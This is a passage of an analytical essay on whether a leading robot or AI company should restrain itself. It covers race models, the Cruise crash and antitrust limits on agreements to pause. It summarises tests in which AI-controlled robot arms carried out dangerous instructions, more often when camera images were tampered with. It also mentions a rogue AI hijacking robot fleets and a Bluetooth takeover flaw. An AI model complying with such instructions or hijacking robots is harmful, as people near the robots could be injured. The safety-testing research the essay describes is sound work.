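The vaccine ban may well have caused many deaths, so although Grace's list shows that people can hold a technology back, it doesn't show that they should. Her examples also depend mostly on laws, professional rules and shared disapproval, which makes them much weaker evidence that one company can slow a technology by itself.

She also thinks people treat any nonzero pressure as if it were unstoppable. That is a useful warning when someone claims that others will get there "soon". Others have already built ordinary humanoids that can walk and carry boxes, and manufacturers are shipping thousands every month. A humanoid that can safely lift a frail patient is much harder to build. In November 2026, after attending the main academic conference on robot learning, the newsletter ChinaTalk reported in *Robots Still Suck* that machines able to do general work without task-by-task programming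 were still a long way off. One roboticist had told its reporters that solving the robot's "brain" would be only about a fifth of the way to making a real difference. But the same article describes how Anthropic and OpenAI are unsettling roboticists, and language models have learned to control robots faster than many people expected.

In the care home example, entering early helps if rivals would have entered within eight years. A could reasonably think they would, but it should expect its estimate to be off by several years.

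### Which robot makers are careful

Premise 2 is the hardest to check, though it is also the easiest to assume. The best public tests come from Robocurve, an American company that measures what robots can do. In September 2026 it published RoboHarm, a test in which AI models controlled the same pair of robot arms and received five dangerous instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Each model received each instruction 20 times. The table combines results from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* and Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*.

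| Model | Refused on safety grounds, out of 100 | Completed the harmful task, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Ai2, a non-profit lab) | 0 | 6 |

Fable refused to stab the doll all 20 times it was asked, but it refused no other task. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act or had a human-like target, so it is unclear which of the two caused the refusals. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, and it failed mostly because it is not very capable.

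The model that never refused did the least damage. A careless company with weak technology can be less dangerous than a fairly careful company with strong technology, at least until the careless one catches up. People who use the replacement argument tend to compare companies' concern for safety, but the number of people hurt also depends on what the robots can do.

RoboHarm compares the makers of AI models, not robot makers, who could add a separate safety layer. It also tests what happens when a person asks for something harmful, but most injuries from robots are accidents.

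The results can change a great deal with the test. In November Robocurve published RoboSpoof, described in ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026). Robocurve gave five models dangerous instructions and tampered with the camera images in some trials. With clear images, the models attempted the task in 81 of 300 trials, or 27%. They attempted it in 88% of trials when the images were blurred, and in 97% when the images were altered to look harmless, for instance by turning the doll into an apple. A model that refuses when it sees a doll may have learned only to recognise dolls, which would not protect people if the camera were dirty.

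An earlier study also found little difference between models. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, quotes a researcher saying, "Every model failed our tests," which included everyday scenes in which someone asked a robot to help with abuse or other unlawful acts. If every model fails, a company can truthfully say that it is more careful than its rivals and still not be nearly careful enough.

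The best-known evidence against a particular robot maker concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that sells some of the cheapest humanoids and robot dogs. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that several Unitree models use to set up Wi-Fi. The robots shared the same built-in encryption keys, so a nearby attacker could take complete control of one, which could then infect other Unitree robots within range. The researchers said they had warned Unitree months earlier and that it had stopped replying. Unitree later said it had fixed most of the problems.

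Shared keys are a basic mistake, and ignoring a warning is worse. But cheap robots get more scrutiny from outsiders, and researchers can buy a small Unitree robot dog for a few thousand dollars, whereas Boston Dynamics' Spot costs about $75,000. A company with no published flaws may be more careful than Unitree, or its robots may only be harder to examine.

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel sued Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, saying the company had fired him as head of product safety for raising safety concerns. He claimed that its robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull, that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that managers had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure called the claims false and said it had fired him for poor performance.

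One former employee's account cannot establish that Figure is reckless, but it does make it harder to assume that the American companies are the careful ones. Figure could face a lawsuit from its head of safety only because it had hired one. A company with no safety staff, in a country where employees rarely sue, would look better than Figure even if it were less careful.

A record of injuries per robot, like the crash record that Waymo publishes, would settle whether a company's rivals are less careful, but no humanoid maker seems to publish one. Waymo is therefore in a much better position than any humanoid company to make this claim about its rivals, although Tesla and Zoox don't publish enough for Waymo to prove it.

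A company's level of care can also change quickly. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues that until regulators decide who is liable when an AI robot hurts someone, market pressure will keep driving companies to deploy quickly instead of carefully. A careful leader would face that pressure too. If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that cutting corners is often competitive. It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX had two crashes that killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large.

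These cases support the fear that reckless companies won't simply go bankrupt. But Volkswagen and Boeing were market leaders when they cut corners under pressure from competitors, so a leader that races to keep reckless companies out could become reckless itself.

### Robots with guns

Armed robots are a rare case in which leading companies publicly gave something up and others did not. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed a letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help anyone else to do so. Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter* gives the full text. The companies also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible", and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

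Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that sells robot dogs to the US military, did not sign. A year earlier it had shown one carrying a rifle at an army trade show. Later events mostly confirmed that someone else would do it:

- In 2023 US Marines tested a rocket launcher on a small robot dog that appeared to be made by Unitree, one of the signers.
- In 2024 Chinese soldiers brought rifle-carrying robot dogs to a joint exercise in Cambodia. The dogs closely resembled Unitree's, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military.
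- In the same year Throwflame, an Ohio company, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for under $10,000.
- Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, has since said openly that it wants to supply humanoids to armies.

So premise 1 was true, and the pledge did not keep weapons off the kind of robot the signers make. It may not even have kept them off the signers' own robots, since attaching a gun to a robot dog takes little more than a bracket and a trigger mechanism, and a buyer can resell a robot to anyone. A maker who wants to prevent this needs to build technical limits into the robot, which the signers promised only to explore.

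The replacement argument supports arming Spot only if Boston Dynamics would have displaced a less careful supplier, and it is hard to see which one. The US military would have had another supplier, and would probably have bought from both. The Chinese military would have gone on using Chinese robots, and might have bought more of them in response. A careful maker could have insisted on safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve every shot, but armies set those rules themselves and would expect any supplier to follow them. For armed robots, then, the argument fails on premise 3 even though premise 1 is correct. Many people seem to stop after showing that others will do it anyway.

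The signers also had a commercial reason. They wrote that weaponised robots would damage public trust in the technology, which they need to sell robots to factories and homes. Companies that arm their robots benefit from trust that the others' restraint helps to protect. Glover thinks this kind of unfairness matters only if it leaves somebody worse off, as when one person stops pushing a car and the rest have to push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, replies that people who care about fairness think it bad whether or not it burdens anyone. The unfairness matters here on either view, because one notorious shooting by a robot dog would hurt every company that sells them.

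### China as the less careful rival

The replacement argument often takes a national form, in which the careless rival is China. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that Chinese dominance in robotics could be dangerous for the United States. It would make Americans depend on Chinese companies for a technology with military uses. Chinese robots in American homes and workplaces could also spy, commit sabotage or help with cyberattacks. They suggest that the US government consider protecting the American robotics industry and countering China's efforts to dominate.

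The worry is reasonable, since Chinese companies already make nearly all the world's humanoids and Unitree's Bluetooth flaw shows how an attacker might hijack them. But Vermeer and colleagues worry about any large number of capable robots, whoever makes them. In their worst scenario, an enemy or a rogue AI exploits a weakness that many robots share and directs them to attack ports and fuel tanks. An American company's million identical humanoids would be a good target for such an attack. They mainly recommend building robots for specialised jobs instead of general ones, setting compulsory levels of security, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. These measures would restrain American companies too, and they acknowledge that most such limits, if not all, would reduce competitiveness.

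The US government has since acted against the Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission put new humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on an import blacklist. A Unitree salesperson told ChinaTalk that the company had licences for all its current models, so the rule affects only later models. Chinese vendors were trying to ship the United States, their largest market after mainland China, as many approved robots as they could.

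This weakens the replacement argument for American companies selling at home. If A declines to sell a new humanoid to American care homes, Unitree can't easily take its place with a new model of its own. The remaining rivals are mostly other American companies, and A would have to show that they are less careful. The argument doesn't change for sales abroad.

Blaming a foreign rival also helps the companies already in the market. American robot makers gain from a ban on cheaper Chinese machines whether or not the machines are dangerous, and competition with China is a more respectable reason to expand than profit. Chinese companies can make the same argument about American ones. In 2021 the Chinese military kept Tesla cars out of its compounds because of their cameras, which favored Tesla's Chinese competitors. These worries may still be justified, but a regulator should want evidence from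 people who don't profit from them.

Grace also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She observes that countries with very different cultures have often ended up with similar rules on risky technologies. Agreement has been easier on cloning, which few governments badly want, than it will be on robots, which armies and manufacturers both want.

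An American company that is sincerely worried about hijacked robots could ask for a security test that every humanoid must pass, including its own. The test would keep out insecure robots whether they were made in China or the United States. An import ban alone would help the company sell more robots without making them any harder to hijack.

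## When it pays a leader to slow down

When a leading company holds back, its rivals may slow down too, carry on as before, or use the chance to overtake. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically, mostly for companies or countries racing to develop very powerful AI. Robot makers differ from those racers in important ways, but the models are still useful for working out what allows a leader to be cautious.

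### A lead makes caution cheaper

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. Precautions therefore lower a team's chance of winning.

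The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all teams know one another's skill, the leader always wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.4 and the same enmity, it chooses 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%.

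The leader can't just decide to be more careful than that. Suppose its lead is 0.2 and it chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60% of the time and the runner-up values that success half as much as its own. So the runner-up cuts its safety and wins, and the chance of disaster is 60% again.

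Halving the enmity lets the leader be as cautious as doubling its lead would. A robot company could therefore gain room for caution by making its rivals less afraid of losing, for instance by promising early to license its safety technology to them.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and a skill range as wide as the safety range, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either team's skill, and 67% if both teams know both. The trailing team can work out how much safety to give up only if it knows how far behind it is.

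### Two companies and a safety threshold

In that model, each team makes one choice and the race ends. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it in September, as leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for slower development.

At every moment, each company picks a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (as fast as it can go). A company's capability is all the progress it has made so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a steady speed between 0 and 1 that neither company controls, so a company that stays at full speed eventually exceeds it.

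Once the more capable company is above the safety threshold, there is a constant danger of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. If the company pauses, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with its existing technology.

*Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means developing only as fast as safety improves. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing strategy in which the follower races to catch up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the companies are level, they wait for the threshold if it is close behind, then advance with it at no risk.

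A leader can benefit from slowing down until its rivals catch up, because a lasting truce between equals may be worth more than first place in a race that could end in disaster.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

Pacing can last only if

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ_eff is the *effective hazard*. The real danger may grow as the companies get further ahead of safety, so this is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same.
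- g is the speed of the safety threshold, so 1 − g is the extra speed that a company gains by racing.
- α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β.

The left-hand side is the danger both companies avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. Calculating the value of each path also requires a discount rate, r, which measures how much less a company values later profits than immediate ones.

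Suppose α − β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, all measured per year. If both companies pace, profits grow at a rate of 0.1, and future profits are worth 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67 times this year's profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.2, but the disaster rate λ adds to the discount rate, so future profits are worth 1 ÷ (0.05 + λ) times this year's profit. Here λ does not depend on how far ahead of safety the companies are.

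| Disaster rate per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5 |

The break-even rate is 0.10, which is (1 − 0.5) × 0.2. This only compares two outcomes that the companies would share, and it is not the full equilibrium result, because neither company can choose what the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither company would gain by abandoning alone. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

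- If λ_eff is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, which puts the upper edge of the middle region at 0.25. At a disaster rate of 0.15, both companies would be better off if both slowed to the speed of safety. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at a rate of 0.25 to avoid a danger of only 0.15. If the rival slows too, the leader stops losing profit to it and gives up growth at a rate of only 0.10. The leader should therefore slow down if it expects its rival to follow, but not otherwise. Slowing alone is worthwhile only when the disaster rate is above 0.25, which is about a 22% chance of disaster a year.

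With these numbers and a disaster rate of 0.15, two evenly matched companies whose progress has outpaced safety should pause only if safety will catch up within about 15 months. If it will take longer, they earn more by continuing to race and accepting the danger. A leader that plans to slow down later may no longer want to when the time comes.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the edges of the middle region fall to 0.04 and 0.10, so at a rate of 0.15 racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety progress as given, but a real leader can influence it by doing safety research and publishing the results.

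### Progress that rivals can't see

Companies usually develop technology for some time before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building something and deploying it, and suppose that each company paces until it sees its rival break the truce, then races from then on. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival reacts. In the example, the truce holds at a disaster rate of 0.15 if neither company can hide its progress for more than about 2.4 years. At a rate of 0.11, where the truce is worth little more than racing, it holds only if neither can hide its progress for more than about five months.

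Fudenberg and Koh recommend openness, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it can be dangerous. The difference comes from whether companies can react to each other. If they choose only once, the runner-up can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. Over a long contest, companies can also use it to respond to cheating, which discourages cheating. Robot makers are in a long contest, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to fit them better. Rivals can count the robots on a street but can't see the next control model being trained in a laboratory, so an outside evaluator with access to the laboratory would help.

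### What one company's pause achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI laboratories that each put half of their computing power into making their systems more capable, together creating a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one laboratory cuts that research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three make the cut, it falls to 6%. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by forecasters, so the comparison between one laboratory and three is more useful than the risk levels.

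A smaller cut by one laboratory might not slow the others. In Gan's model, rivals even speed up in response if the prize for winning is small compared with what every laboratory keeps whether or not it wins.

On the other hand, a leader may lose less by pausing than it fears. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a leader that stops when its rival is six months behind. The rival needs 12 months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A rival with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A robot maker whose competitors mostly imitate its designs can therefore pause longer without losing its lead than one whose competitors do their own research.

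The best time to pause depends on how much of the safety work will still be useful for more advanced systems. In the scenario used by *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), if all safety knowledge carries over, a 12-month pause does the most good when it starts immediately. If only half carries over, and safety research becomes three times as productive along the way, the best time to start is about nine months in. But a pause started then cuts the risk of catastrophe only slightly more than an immediate one, by 48 percentage points instead of 45. In robotics, knowing how to stop a wheeled cart carries over only partly to a humanoid that falls over when it stops, so some of the safety work has to wait until the humanoid exists.

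### How people play when they fall behind

These models assume that companies calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them for a simple race, with each player acting as a company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

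The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of the game's money, or split it in a tie. A winner who had played unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs.

Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The researchers arrived at the finding in the title by looking through the data afterwards, so it is weaker evidence.

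Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result is barely statistically significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. Players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent were, by the estimates, slightly more likely to take risks when they were ahead.

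The effect of the opponent's behaviour was more robust. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80%. A leading company may therefore do more to make its rivals careless by visibly cutting corners than by being ahead.

### A lead that makes rivals desperate

Even so, a leader's success could make other companies more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on rival states, suggests that this depends on the size of the lead. It compares the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat, and those far behind give up, but those somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner. In the paper's model, a capable laggard takes this risk when it strongly dislikes the leader. A moderate lead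 over a hostile rival may therefore be more dangerous than a small or large one.

Suppose Company A's rivals rush to catch up, and their rate rises from 20 serious injuries per 10,000 robots to 24. Their robots then cause 160 more serious injuries a year. Halving A's share to ease the pressure on them would add 480 a year, even if their rate fell back to 20. A cap on sales is therefore a poor way to keep rivals from rushing. Sharing the contact-detecting stop is better, because it helps them catch up without taking more risks.

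### Spending the lead on safety

In the Cold Takes post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky suggested another use for a lead. He imagined an AI company so dominant that its competitors would need months to catch up. It could put its money, best people and AI systems into safety research and publish the results for everyone to use. It could also offer rivals a share of its profits in return for enough control to keep them from deploying dangerous systems.

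Suppose Company A is about to release a new control model that would cut its robots' injury rate from 4 to 3, preventing 60 serious injuries a year. It could instead delay the model for a year and have the same engineers adapt its stop to rivals' robots. If that led rivals to fit the stop a year sooner, it would prevent 400 injuries. Delaying the model would be much better for safety, because rivals' robots cause most of the injuries in this market. It would be worse for A's profits, unless A charged a royalty.

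Karnofsky saw that his plan needs a company to be both careful and successful, and that these goals conflict. A company that spends freely on other people's safety may not stay ahead for long. Another danger is that every company will believe it is the careful one and use the plan to justify racing until some later date, much as companies use the replacement argument. Nobody has said how a company would know that the date had come. Waiting is also risky in robotics, where a company can lose its lead quickly.

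### Asking the follower to stop first

A 2026 proposal argues that a company certain to lose a race to build superintelligent AI gains nothing by chasing the leader, and that the chase makes the leader hurry. If the follower stops, and the leader can verify that it has, the leader can slow down too. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the follower has given the leader a bigger lead, which the leader can use to improve safety.

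Slowing down pays a leader only under demanding conditions. The follower must have almost no chance of winning, must gain little from coming second, and must prefer the leader's victory to a disaster. The leader must be confident that it could start again in time if the follower did. A leader could meet some of these conditions by racing until nobody could catch it, but racing would add to the danger if the follower never stopped.

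The proposal does not suit robots, because second or third place in a robot market is worth having. A company such as UBTECH, third in humanoids and growing fast, would lose sales by stopping.

### Whether robot makers share disasters

Most of these models assume that one disaster ruins everybody, but in the laboratory game a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Robot accidents are mostly like those setbacks. If a robot arm breaks a worker's wrist, the worker suffers and the maker may have to pay, but other makers keep selling. Each company then has a selfish reason to avoid its own accidents but little reason to support a general slowdown, and it might even gain customers when a careless rival hurts someone.

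An even more important assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model is that the danger comes from the most advanced technology, so a pause by the leader limits it. In Company A's market, most of the danger comes from the less advanced robots. If A paused, its rivals' robots would still cause 800 serious injuries a year, and more if the rivals took A's customers.

Slowing down therefore makes sense for hazardous technology, which becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, but not for protective technology, because the leader would be withholding something that reduces harm.

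A hack or a fault that affects several makers' robots at once could still hurt the whole industry. A regulator can also respond to one company's failure by restricting every company, as the Chinese government did when it suspended all new robotaxi licences after Baidu's outage in Wuhan.

### What Cruise's crash did to Waymo

The best real-world test is the crash that ended Cruise. In the summer of 2023, Cruise and Waymo were close competitors in San Francisco. That August, California's utilities regulator voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides (Fortune, 2023). People in the city were already complaining about both. ABC7 News' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* reports that the authorities had asked both companies for data on stalled and erratic cars and received vague replies.

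When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian on October 2, the company did not volunteer this to the authorities. McCarty Carino (2023) reported in *Progress toward a driverless future hits the brakes* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Cruise's driverless cars later that month, saying the company had misrepresented safety data. Cruise then stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Automotive World reported that by mid-December Cruise had dismissed nine executives and was cutting 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff.

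Some of the damage spread to other companies. In Marketplace's *The autonomous vehicle industry hits another roadblock* (2023), transport journalist Andrew Hawkins said the episode was a sign that the industry had a trust problem. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023) described every self-driving company as struggling for acceptance, and quoted safety experts who thought Cruise's and Waymo's safety studies both relied on limited or skewed data.

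But the state banned Cruise and let Waymo keep driving. WRVO (2023), a public radio station, reported that Waymo had avoided much of the anger that built up over the summer. Engadget's *In 2023, Cruise's robotaxi dreams took a necessary hiatus* described Waymo as the only company left.

The crash probably helped Waymo commercially by removing its closest competitor, Cruise. Nobody knows how fast Waymo would have grown with Cruise still in the market, or how many cities became warier of all robotaxis. But in the models, a disaster ruins the careful company along with the careless one, and that did not happen to Waymo.

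A company that expects to survive its rivals' accidents has much less reason to agree with them to slow down. In the earlier example, with a disaster rate of 0.15, pacing was worth 6.67 and racing 5. If only one disaster in three ended a company's profits, the rate that mattered to the company would be 0.05, and racing would be worth 10.

Cruise lost almost everything after a crash that a human driver started, which is a strong reason for any company to be careful with its own machines. Before the crash, Cruise was expanding into other cities even though its cars had drawn criticism. WRVO mentions internal documents showing that the cars had trouble detecting children, and a report that remote staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles.

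California punished Cruise largely for misleading officials, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen to an honest company after a similar crash. The concealment may also explain why Waymo escaped the consequences, since misleading a regulator is plainly one company's fault. Outsiders had no such reason to excuse other companies after Baidu's unexplained outage.

Waymo could also point to its own crash record, but no humanoid maker seems to publish a comparable injury record. If a competitor's humanoid killed someone in their home, customers and regulators would have little evidence that the leader's robots were any safer, and the accident could hurt the leader far more than Cruise's crash hurt Waymo. A leading humanoid maker therefore has a selfish reason to publish its injury data and help its rivals build safer robots before such an accident happens.

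## Who should do the restraining: the company, the industry or the state

Some restraint might be right, such as not selling heavy humanoids to care homes until tests show that the robots can fall without crushing anyone. Each maker could decide this alone, the makers could agree on it together, or a government could require it.

A company knows its own robots best, because its engineers see the failed tests and near misses long before a regulator does. It can also stop selling them immediately, whereas ISO expects its standard for balancing robots to take about three years. But a company that decides alone whether to restrain itself has a stake in the decision.

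### Judging one's own case

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race when he made the call.

Companies also answer to investors. iDNES.cz notes that a slowdown would conflict with investors' expectations, huge spending on data centres and chips, and the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were then planning. A humanoid maker that has borrowed money to build a factory would face similar pressure.

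Even a company with written limits may leave itself a way out. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model was extremely good at hacking. The pause was expensive, but in 2025 OpenAI had changed its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A robot maker with such a rule could lower its safeguards to match those of its least careful rival.

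A company may also describe an ordinary business decision as restraint. Outsiders can ask three questions about it:

1. Did it cost the company something that it would otherwise have kept?
2. Can outsiders check that the company did it?
3. Does it raise rivals' costs?

Six robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots. Most of them probably gave up few sales by doing so, because they sold mainly to factories, warehouses and researchers. Outsiders could spot a gun on a robot but could not check how carefully the signers vetted their customers. The pledge did not restrict companies that didn't sign, and it may have sent them some military customers.

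Anthropic's recent delay is harder to judge. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing. The filing is better evidence than an essay, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

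It is unclear how much the delay cost Anthropic. The company had released new models that month, and its shares rose about 7% on the day of the news, though index funds had to buy them that day. The delay did nothing to rivals, but Amodei announced it together with a proposed law that would make every leading AI company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Rivals could reasonably worry about such a law.

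| Act | Did it cost much? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it raise rivals' costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo opens its seat belt patent | Probably not | Yes | No, it lowers them |
| Six robot makers promise not to arm their robots | Probably not | Partly | No |
| Anthropic delays training a model | Unclear | Barely | No, but the law proposed with it might |

Volvo gave up little, yet its act did far more good than the other two have so far. What a company gives up is evidence of its motives, but the public should care more about the effect on rivals. For example, SawStop offered to open one patent once a rule took effect. That offer was easy to check, but the rule would have cost SawStop's rivals far more than it would have cost SawStop.

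A sincere company can also be wrong. Company A would be wrong to halve its market share out of concern about its own power if more dangerous rivals then filled the gap.

### Restraint as a collective action problem

Companies that would all prefer to be careful may still rush because each expects the others to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this a collective action problem. All would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by not cooperating. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact, and the companies can still compete on everything else.

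Suppose two makers of humanoid robots each decide whether to spend an extra year on testing. The table shows one company's profit in millions of dollars, and the other company faces the same choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 50 | 10 |
| Company rushes | 70 | 30 |

Each company earns 20 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had tested.

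Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. In this example, the companies could gain more if both test (the 50) or lose more if both rush (the 30). A company could lose less by testing alone (the 10) or gain less by rushing alone (the 70). Each company could also have more trust that the other will test.

Trust alone doesn't help here, because rushing pays better even if the rival is certain to test. But if both companies publish their injury records, and customers avoid a maker that rushes when a more careful one is available, the payoff for rushing while the rival tests might fall from 70 to 40. A company should then test if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If a large hospital chain also promises orders to any maker that finishes the tests, the payoff for testing while the rival rushes might rise from 10 to 25, and a one-third chance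 is enough.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward each other for meeting higher standards. All of them listed OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were writing about their own industry. They admit that a race to the bottom happens only if being first brings a real advantage, which it does not always do. In robotics that advantage is doubtful, given how quickly AGIBOT lost market share.

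They argue that drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. In the example, a $30 million penalty for any company that rushes would make testing the better choice whatever its rival did, so the companies wouldn't need to trust each other.

Some collective action problems should be left unsolved, though. In a price war, every seller would earn more if they all kept prices high, but each undercuts the others, which is good for buyers. Competition law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to keep prices high, and an agreement to be careful can look much like an agreement to sell less.

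### What competitors may agree on

US courts weigh the good and bad effects of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons for them. If three makers of humanoid robots agreed not to sell to care homes until 2028, a court could easily treat this as an agreement to limit output. Care homes would have fewer robots to choose from, and none of the three companies would risk losing those customers to the other two.

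Safety is a poor defence for agreements that limit competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (O'Keefe, 2021) describes a 1978 US Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this reasoning "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US competition law. It held that Congress had decided competition was good, and that judges could not make an exception for dangerous goods and services.

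In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies antitrust law to AI companies. A pause works only if the companies commit to it, check on one another and punish cheating, but these features also help prove that they made an agreement. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, though still risky. Even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in litigation and risk paying triple damages.

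A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so this rule doesn't affect it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing companies may not need an agreement either, since each one watches the other's speed and responds. But talking publicly about a slowdown can be enough to bring a lawsuit. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal deal to slow down. As evidence they cite an essay by Amodei and the favourable replies that the other companies' leaders posted the same day. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the subscribers object to the companies slowing down together, not to each company doing so by itself.

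The robot makers' pledge on weapons was also a joint promise not to make a product, and O'Keefe notes that such agreements are usually illegal. Nobody seems to have sued over it, perhaps because few customers wanted the product.

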